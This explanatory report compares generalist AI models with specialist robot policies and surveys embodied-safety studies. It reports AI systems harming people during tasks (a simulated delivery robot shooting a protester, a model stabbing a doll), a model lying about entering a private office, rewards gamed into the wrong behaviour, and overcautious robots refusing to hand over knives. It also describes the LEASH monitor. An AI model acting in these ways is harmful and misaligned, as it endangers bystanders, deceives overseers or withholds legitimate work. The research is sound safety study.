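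Good rewards in simulation don't guarantee a working robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a Eureka reward for a four-legged robot, written without randomised physics or an instruction to keep the movement safe. On the real robot, the resulting policy had a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second. In a successor, DrEureka, the language model also chooses the randomisation ranges, and the resulting policies walked on a real robot without further training. Another system, Eurekaverse, writes increasingly difficult training courses, on which a robot learned parkour.

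A trained policy can also score highly on a reward that is wrong, so somebody still has to watch what the policy does. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions a generated reward that was supposed to make a robot fold a chair but encouraged it to unfold the chair, and another that taught pushing instead of picking up.

In all these systems, the language model produces the specialist rather than replacing it. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) says that "what ships is still weights", meaning a trained policy that runs on the robot without the language model. The language model's delay therefore no longer matters once the robot is moving, as with Astra's piano program. Faster simulation makes the approach more practical. If training with each candidate reward took 15 minutes, as Seo and colleagues' walking policy did, one graphics card could test a round of 16 rewards in four hours.

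## Is a generalist policy one agent or a bundle of services?

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) behave more like a bundle of services than one agent, because they often fail when a task combines skills they learned separately. General language models such as GPT-6 Astra combine abilities much more freely, so their capabilities look like those of a single agent. This doesn't show that they have goals of their own that persist across tasks.

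### What each reading predicts

A policy that uses the same weights for every task can be seen as a single agent with broad competence, just as a person who can cook and drive is one person. It can also be seen as a bundle of services stored in one network, where the prompt selects one of many learned behaviours, each of which ends with the episode. On this view, the success of generalist policies does not refute Drexler's picture of AI as many task-bounded services (CAIS). Oliver Sourbut offers a version of this view when he guesses that Gato recognises its task and then runs a separate skill.

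| | One agent | Bundle of services |
|---|---|---|
| Known skills in a new combination | Usually works | Fails, or produces the nearest stored behaviour |
| Help between tasks | Common, even between unlike tasks | Mostly between close relatives |
| Goals | Can persist across tasks | End with the episode |
| Changing one skill | Affects others | Leaves others intact |

If learning a new skill damages an old one, that is only weak evidence about whether a policy is one agent or a bundle of services. PaLM-E lost language ability when it learned to plan for robots, and SIMA 2's science score fell by a fifth when it learned to play games. Such losses could occur in an integrated agent or in separate skills that compete for the same weights.

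Transfer between tasks has a similar problem as evidence. Training on stacking red blocks on blue ones helped Gato learn to stack blue on green, but none of its training helped it learn the Atari game Boxing. This pattern fits a bundle of services, but even transfer would not rule one out, because separate services can share parts, such as the ability to locate a block. Combinations that nobody demonstrated are a better test, because a store of separate behaviours would contain no entry for them.

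### Gato's map of its tasks

Reed and colleagues published a two-dimensional map of how Gato represents 11 of its tasks. For each task, they ran 100 stretches of 128 tokens through the network, each from a different episode, and averaged each stretch's vectors at layer 12 of 24. They then reduced each average to 50 numbers and plotted it as a point using t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together.

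Episodes of the same task formed clear clusters, and tasks from the same domain lay near each other. Web pages with pictures largely overlapped with plain text, while tasks involving actions formed separate clusters. A pole-balancing task that Gato had never trained on appeared beside another task from the same family.

The map's clusters could come from a single agent as well as from a bundle of services. Recordings of one pianist playing 11 pieces would also cluster by piece. The averages include what Gato observed as well as what it did, and in an Atari game, 128 tokens cover more than 110 image patches and only about six button presses. The clusters may therefore mostly reflect differences between inputs, such as Atari screens and joint readings. A map of the raw inputs, or of an untrained network, would show how much of the clustering came from learning.

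The gaps on the map are also hard to interpret, because t-SNE preserves neighbours much better than distances. The plot shows that Gato's middle layer contains enough information to tell the tasks apart, but finding out whether two tasks use the same internal mechanisms requires an experiment that changes the network or gives it a task that mixes skills.

### Policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

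If the prompt selects the behaviour, changing the prompt should change the behaviour. In many VLAs, though, the behaviour also depends heavily on the scene. Lian and colleagues showed that when each scene goes with one task, a policy without instructions can do almost as well as one with them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens when the scene and the instruction disagree, in *When Vision Overrides Language*.

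One study tested policies on 50 new, feasible tasks set in familiar scenes from the LIBERO benchmark. π0.5, fine-tuned on the original tasks, carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of attempts and did the old training task instead in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. On one group of 15 tasks, removing the object used in the old task raised π0.5's success from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policy could evidently do many of the new tasks, but a familiar object triggered the old behaviour.

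Negating the instruction has little effect either. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 attempts when "do not" was added to the start of the instruction. The instruction still reaches the network's later layers, but it has little influence on the models' actions when the scene already suggests a task. A simple classifier could tell from the internal activity of five VLAs, with over 99% accuracy, whether the prompt was, for example, correct, empty or negated.

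Fang and colleagues' remedy runs two predictions, one with the instruction (a_vℓ) and one from the images alone (a_v), and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_v + ω(a_vℓ − a_v).

Suppose the images alone would move the gripper 2 cm left, towards the familiar object, and adding the instruction reduces this to 1 cm. With ω = 3, the result is −2 + 3 × (−1 + 2) = 1, so the gripper moves 1 cm to the right. The best version raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, but it still did the old task more often than the new one.

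Changes to training can help more, but they may involve a trade-off. Xu and colleagues tested LangForce, Lian and colleagues' method for making a policy depend on language, on altered LIBERO tasks. When the instruction named a different object, LangForce succeeded 10% to 48% of the time, depending on the task group, while π0.5 never exceeded 1%. When the objects had swapped places, LangForce succeeded 4% to 11% of the time on three groups, compared with 17% to 38% for π0.5. LangForce's stronger attention to words seems to have weakened its response to the layout.

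### Can VLAs recombine what they know?

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) built an unusually clean test. A robot has to pick up one of four coloured cubes and put it on one of four coloured plates, which makes 16 combinations. The training demonstrations covered only the four with matching colours, so they included every cube and every plate but left out 12 combinations.

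| Model | Demonstrated combinations | New combinations | New combinations, with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 8.4% | 84.2% |
| π0 | 100% | 2.8% | 64.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 72.1% |

The first two columns of results are close to what the bundle reading predicts. In one trial on a real robot, π0.5 picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one. However, all the demonstrations fit the rule "put each cube on the plate of its own colour", so the failure may be due as much to an ambiguous set of examples as to limits in the network's ability to combine skills.

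Yang and colleagues' remedy, CRAFT, removes the ambiguity without new demonstrations. During training, the software keeps an image but changes the instruction to a new combination. It looks up a demonstration of whichever skill the new instruction requires at that moment, such as "place on green", and trains the network to represent the two situations as the same skill. On the real robot, this raised success on new combinations from 9 of 60 attempts to 43 of 60. The method assumes the steps always come in the same order. Adding a third step, pressing a coloured button, reduced success in simulation to between 32% and 63%.

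π0 may already store its skills in a form that allows recombination. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, studied a version that could put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on a cabinet, but couldn't put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li recorded the network's average internal activity at the words of each known instruction, which gives one pattern, T, per task. While the robot attempted the new task, the software changed the activity h to

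h′ = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂),

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the attempt. At the start this pushes the network towards the task with the right object, and by the end towards the task with the right destination. Success on 20 recombined tasks rose from 9% to 83%, with ten attempts at each.

π0 apparently had the component skills and could join them smoothly, but a person had to choose the two source tasks and set the timing. In Drexler's terms, it lacked a service to coordinate the others.

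Better training data can supply some of that coordination. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on scenes that each allow several tasks, so that it had to use the instruction. With one arm, it succeeded in 46.7% of attempts at new combinations and 62.8% of attempts at familiar tasks. With two arms, the figures were 37.5% and 68.7%.

In the same study, GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model from OpenAI that wasn't trained on any of the demonstrations, fell only from 41.2% to 34.7% on the same two sets of two-armed tasks. Most of π0.5's larger drop therefore probably comes from the new combinations being unfamiliar rather than harder. Even so, a policy that completes more than a third of the new combinations is doing more than a store of fixed routines could. How much a VLA resembles a bundle seems to depend on its training data as well as its design.

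The Toyota team's policy, which usually managed new combinations of familiar objects without fine-tuning, supports the same conclusion. Physical Intelligence goes further in *π0.7*, reporting "strong signs of compositional generalization", such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. But π0.7 can use two other networks, and when it does, the new combination should be credited to the whole system. One network produces the next step in words, and the other, built from a 14-billion-parameter image generator, produces a picture of what the scene should look like shortly afterwards.

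Some designers divide the policy further so that it can recombine skills. *SkillVLA* (2026) gives each arm of a two-armed robot its own skill description and action network, with a planner above them. A new pairing of left-hand and right-hand skills then breaks down into two familiar skills. The VLA becomes more flexible because it works more like a set of services.

### Shared and separate parts inside a VLA

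Grant and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of π0.5's action expert during task A, then wrote it into the network while the robot faced the scene for task B. The robot followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm, the recorded activity made π0.5 perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts when transferred in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still reached for its old position in all 50 attempts.

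Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs store motor programs tied to fixed positions, but this result is weaker evidence for that than it looks. The edits were in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, and the software repeated them at every step, which comes close to replaying the recorded commands. Without the edits, the same policy reached for the object in its new position. Li's observation that VLAs fine-tuned on LIBERO go to an object's old position even without edits supports the claim better.

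The effects of the edits also depended on which part of the network was changed. In SmolVLA, replacing activity in the action part sent the arm to the wrong place, while replacing it in the vision-language part mostly made the robot stall. In four of the five VLAs, an edit to the vision-language part could restore the choice of task when the robot had no instruction. For every task, these networks seem to use one part mainly to select the goal and another mainly to carry it out, whereas a bundle of stored services would have separate parts for different tasks.

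Other experiments remove single features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each of which will, researchers hope, have a recognisable meaning. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the cases they tested, depending on the VLA. But at most layers of the action parts of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of removals cut a task's success rate by 50 points or more. Such severe damage was rare in the other three models. Whether editing one skill harms others may therefore depend on the VLA.

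*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) mentions a project that sorts features into general and memorised ones, and warns that a robot can succeed without any general understanding of its task. A single policy can contain both kinds of feature, so each reading, one agent or a bundle of services, may be right about a different part of it.

### Does a general language model change the answer?

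GPT-6 Astra is much more like one agent than the VLAs are, at least in its abilities. The same weights that control a robot arm also write software. The model has also solved equations with blocks, a task that every public robot policy failed, by combining arithmetic with arm control without any demonstration of the two together.

GPT-6.1-Sol shows a similar breadth. On two-armed tasks with kinds of objects absent from the demonstrations, it succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 41.2% on the standard tasks. π0.5's success rate fell from 68.7% on the standard tasks to 18.6%. The comparison favours GPT-6.1-Sol in one way, because it was probably familiar with these kinds of objects from the web, while they were new to the fine-tuned policies. But if a generalist policy is one agent, we would expect it to use what it learned in one setting in another.

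Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is also a general model with no separate set of weights for robots, but its overall RoboDojo score is weak evidence for either side of the dispute. Scores on individual tasks would be more useful, especially tasks that combine abilities in unusual ways.

A defender of the bundle reading could reply that Astra is just a very large bundle with an excellent selector. But if the selector can assemble suitable behaviour for almost any new instruction, such a bundle differs little from a broadly competent agent. The two sides would then disagree mostly about how to describe Astra's abilities, though they would still disagree about its goals.

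In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Astra worked much like one of Drexler's services. The researchers set the goal of each attempt, and Astra kept no memory of earlier attempts. Other harnesses (the software around the model) let Astra keep notes, so whether a goal lasts beyond one task depends partly on the harness.

Whether a generalist policy is one agent also depends on its weights. A tendency learned in training is present in every episode, even if the model keeps no memory between episodes. Robot benchmarks can't detect a lasting aim of this kind, because they assign a goal and measure whether the robot reaches it. A better test would give the same model many unrelated goals and look for something it pursues in all of them.

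### Weights, goals and deployment

"One agent" can refer to three different kinds of unity. A system has unity of weights if the same parameters do every task. It has unity of goals if its behaviour across tasks serves a common aim. And it has unity of deployment if it runs as one continuing system, with shared memory and control over the same resources. Actual systems mix these in different ways:

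| System | Weights | Goals | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of π0.5 on unconnected robots | The same | Whatever each owner asks for | Separate |
| The four Gemini 4 Argon agents that beat *Minecraft* | The same | One shared goal | Four agents working together |
| Astra reviewing π0.5's movements | Different | One assigned task | One robot |

Gato used one set of weights for 604 tasks, but we can't infer from this whether it had a lasting aim. The *Minecraft* team pursued one goal for 27 hours, but a person had set that goal. A system that divides a job among several networks can still pursue one goal for a long time, as companies and armies do with separate people.

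In his concession about language models, Drexler gave up much of his original forecast about weights but kept the idea of bounded tasks. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he proposed that some AI systems generate plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them before further systems act. Copies of one language model could fill several of those roles. On this reading, CAIS is more a recommendation about how to deploy trained models than a prediction about what training will produce.

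One of the main arguments against that recommendation predates CAIS. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act for themselves will outcompete systems that only advise, because they don't have to wait for people and because choosing their own actions helps them learn. The robot results partly support this. Astra did far better when it could intervene in π0.5's movements than when it only set subgoals. But this integration happens within a single task and creates no obvious need for goals that outlast the task.

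Shared weights also weaken a safety argument in Drexler's original report, even if the services stay separate. Drexler argued that people could prevent AI systems from colluding partly by giving them different knowledge and purposes. If the planner, the critic and the robot controller are all copies of one model, they are likely to have the same blind spots, so the critic may miss the planner's mistakes.

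## Does safe behaviour carry over when a language model controls a robot?

Language models often use a robot to carry out dangerous requests that they refuse in chat. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the same five hazardous requests in different forms. The models refused 73% of the time when the requests were written questions, but only 19% of the time when they controlled simulated robot arms from camera images.

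Whether safe behaviour carries over to robots affects whether a general model can replace a specialist, because the two can do different kinds of harm. A controller trained only to sort metal brackets can injure someone who gets in its way, but nobody can get it to mix cleaning products, because it never learned to pour. GPT-6 Astra can attempt a much wider range of jobs, including harmful ones. It has also learned what knives and toddlers are, and has had safety training that the bracket sorter lacks. If that training works mainly in chat, replacing a specialist with a general model adds the wider abilities without much of the protection.

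### The same situation in words and in a simulated room

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The study came out of the Fellows Program at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the scenarios were written hypotheticals, but they did much worse when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations, often because they failed to understand their surroundings.

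Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. It may not have grasped who would receive the knife, in which case better vision would help. Claude Fable 5.1's failure was one of honesty, because in 62 of 100 simulations it denied entering a private office when it knew or suspected that it had.

Written hypotheticals also make hazards easier to notice. If the text mentions a toddler and a knife, the model doesn't have to find them in an image. The gap between text and simulation therefore reflects both the difficulty of noticing a hazard and any change in how the model responds to it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates don't reflect how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

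### RoboHarm

Robocurve, an organisation that tests AI models on robots, published the first results from its RoboHarm benchmark on 18 September 2026. The test used two real arms and five scenes. One instruction was openly violent, though its target was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary but involved hidden dangers from pressure, electricity, a battery or household chemicals. Each of three models received every instruction 20 times, for 300 trials in all. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) gives the results:

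| Model | Refusals on safety grounds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

Fable refused the doll task every time and never refused any other. MolmoAct2, a VLA with no way to refuse in words, did the least damage because it was bad at the tasks. A better-trained version might well complete more of them, so its low score shouldn't count as safety.

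The 300 trials cover a narrow range of situations. Each task had one scene and one wording, so 20 attempts measure how consistently a model handles that scene but give little evidence about other kitchens or phrasings. The surviving records also don't fully establish which appliances had power or what was in every container. The trials therefore measure whether models would attempt a hazardous task, and many may have posed no real danger.

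### Did the models fail to notice, or fail to care?

Sun and colleagues' October study used the same five tasks to find out what causes the drop in refusals. They kept each model the same and changed how it received the request:

| Form of the request, in simulation | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A user asks for written instructions | 73% |
| The model is told that it controls a robot, and writes a plan | 84% |
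| The model writes a program for the robot | 25% |
| The model chooses gripper positions from images | 19% |
| The same, with a written list of the objects | 18% |
| The model chooses joint angles from images | 19% |

Poor vision doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because giving the models a list of the objects didn't bring many refusals back. With the same list, the models refused between 73% and 97% of the written robot requests involving the can, the toaster and the battery, but they never refused those three tasks when they controlled the arms. Telling a model that it controls a robot wasn't enough to lower refusals, since the models refused most often when they only had to write the plan.

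The pattern was the same on physical arms. Six models that chose gripper positions refused 18% of 612 trials. Three models that chose joint angles refused 41% of 252 trials, more than the 31% for joint control in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every written request, refused none of its trials on the real robot.

In the transcripts from the real robot, two of OpenAI's models sometimes mistook the doll for a bag. In other cases, the model identified an object but didn't work out what would happen to it. Fable read the warning labels in 21 of 22 chemical trials with gripper control, and went ahead in 18 of them. Models agreed to heat the pressurised can in 174 trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite these dangers in chat. Such cases are hard to call failures of values, because the model may never have connected what it knew with what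 it was doing.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour with the doll is harder to excuse. In three real attempts, it correctly identified the doll and attacked it anyway. Stabbing a doll isn't violence against a person, but the model had refused to stab it in every written test with the same list of objects.

Robot control can also make a model more cautious. Both Claude models answered all 20 written requests about the doll, but Fable refused every time in the September robot trials. Across the October trials, models refused the doll task 69 times before moving, 35 of them because the doll might have been a real infant. A robot that refuses for this reason might comply once it has a clearer view.

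The models also rarely reconsidered a task once they had started it. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals on the real robot came mid-task, usually after a wrist camera had shown an object up close. In 11 of those 12 cases, the warning sign was already visible in the first image. A robot that checks for danger only at the start could easily miss a hazard that appears later.

### A delivery that goes wrong

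*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) examined what models do when nobody asks for anything harmful. Five models each controlled a simulated robot that had to deliver a package. The robot carried several tools, including a weapon, and something unexpected happened on the way.

In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, then continued with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

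Some people would defend using force to protect the worker, though few would want a delivery robot to make that decision by itself. Shooting someone to get through a door has no such defence. The models also behaved differently from one another, so giving a language model control of a robot doesn't inevitably lead it to use a weapon. But 30 runs without a shooting are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 12% in that scene. The robot was also simulated, and the models may have treated the scene as a game or a test.

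### Tests that ask and tests that act

A developer can test a model's judgement without moving a robot. ASIMOV, from Google DeepMind researchers, is one of the best-known benchmarks for this. According to *EmbodiSafety* (2026), such tests examine whether a model follows rules and recognises danger. *EmbodiSafety* also tests what the model would do about the danger. Its 1,632 tasks are set in homes, workplaces, factories and public places, and the right response may be to continue, change the plan or get help from a person. Across sixteen models, it found a gap between judging a risk correctly and choosing a workable way to handle it.

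*SayDo* (2026) compares language models' judgement in chat with their behaviour in a continuing loop of images and actions. Its eleven tasks involve hidden hazards in laboratories and homes. Each task has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't score well by refusing everything, and some versions offer a safe way to do what the user wants. When the models controlled the robot, they gave in to an insistent operator more often than in chat and used the safe alternative less often.

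ASIMOV scores can therefore help rule out models that don't recognise hazards, but they can't establish that the others will act on what they recognise. Simulated control tests come closer to showing this, though the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) warns that safety scores from simulation don't necessarily carry over to real robots.

### Limits outside the model

If refusals are unreliable, engineers can put limits between the model and the motors. Industrial robots already have caps on speed and force, minimum distances from people, collision detection and emergency stops. These limits work whatever commands the model sends. Halving an arm's speed, for example, cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Popular AI recommends putting these limits below the language model, along with rules about who may authorise which actions.

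These limits can't catch a hazard that depends on what an object is. An arm can move slowly, touch nobody and still lower a phone into a bowl of water. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tried to cover such cases with a second AI model that reviews what the first one wants to do. The reviewer reads the current camera images and gives a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score isn't above a set threshold, the software blocks the action. The review happens at three points:

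1. Before the job starts, the reviewer checks the instruction and can end the job.
2. Before each movement, it checks the proposed action. If it rejects a route that takes a cup of water over a laptop, the language model has to find another.
3. During a longer movement, it checks again just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something.

The language model also receives the written safety rules that the reviewer uses. Zhu and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 92 simulated tasks and once on each of 13 tasks with a real arm. Some tasks were harmful from the start. In others, the danger came from the route, a sudden event such as a cat jumping into the target basket, a malicious written note, or something the user had said earlier.

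| Model | Harm in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harm on the real arm, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 of 13 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 of 13 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 of 13 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 → 5 of 13 |

"Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. For Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the whole system added less than 2% to the average time per simulated run and about half a cent to the run's cost, so expense is a poor reason to leave it out.

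The simulated results are good evidence that outside checks can prevent most of the harm these tests provoke. The real-arm results are much weaker evidence, since no harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 25%. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the reviewer separately from the written rules. The reviewer blocked about half of the simulated jobs that were harmful from the start, and Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves, so the rules may account for much of the reduction in harm.

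LEASH worked worst with models that controlled the robot poorly. Grok 4.7 hit the table and a wrist camera, and GPT-6 Luna moved the arm so unpredictably in early trials that Zhu and colleagues left it out of the real tests. Conventional limits on speed and force are better suited to failures like these, so a robot would need them as well as a system like LEASH.

When working near people, the models had the opposite problem and were too cautious to finish some tasks. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each completed 11 of the 13 real tasks safely with LEASH. None of them managed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. They usually stopped or never began, with or without LEASH, although Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Stopping is better than injuring someone, but a robot that can't hand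 over a knife can't do all of a human kitchen assistant's work.

### What a buyer can check

Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that most robots in use today do one repetitive job. This makes them comparatively easy to test. About 3,000 harmless runs in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that a robot causes harm in fewer than one run in a thousand. A robot that repeats one movement could finish that test within days, and the result would apply to nearly everything it will ever do.

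Testing a general model 3,000 times on one job provides little evidence of how it will behave on the next. A robot that can perform 20 actions on 100 objects, with any other object as the destination, can receive 198,000 different commands, before counting different rooms and people. The result can also change with the software around the model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals did. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes a study in which every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The researchers call for independent certification like that in aviation or medicine. A robot's certificate would have to cover a particular combination of model, software, body and permitted jobs, and an update to any of them could require new tests.

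A specialist is easier to check but can still cause harm. Conventional factory robots have killed workers who came within their reach, and a machine that can't recognise a person depends on fences and sensors to keep people away. A general model at least has some chance of detecting a hand in a basket. Training on robot data doesn't guarantee safety either. In a smaller simulated test by Zhu and colleagues, one commercial robot model, PokeBot's RoboAPI, caused harm in 59% of 39 runs. Another, the Dream API, caused no harm but completed only 28% of its runs safely and successfully.

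An operator can recover some of the specialist's advantage by giving a general model only the tools and permissions that a job requires. A delivery robot doesn't need a weapon, and GPT-5.6 couldn't have shot the protester without one. Dangerous tools are harder to withhold when the job requires them, as when a kitchen robot needs a knife.
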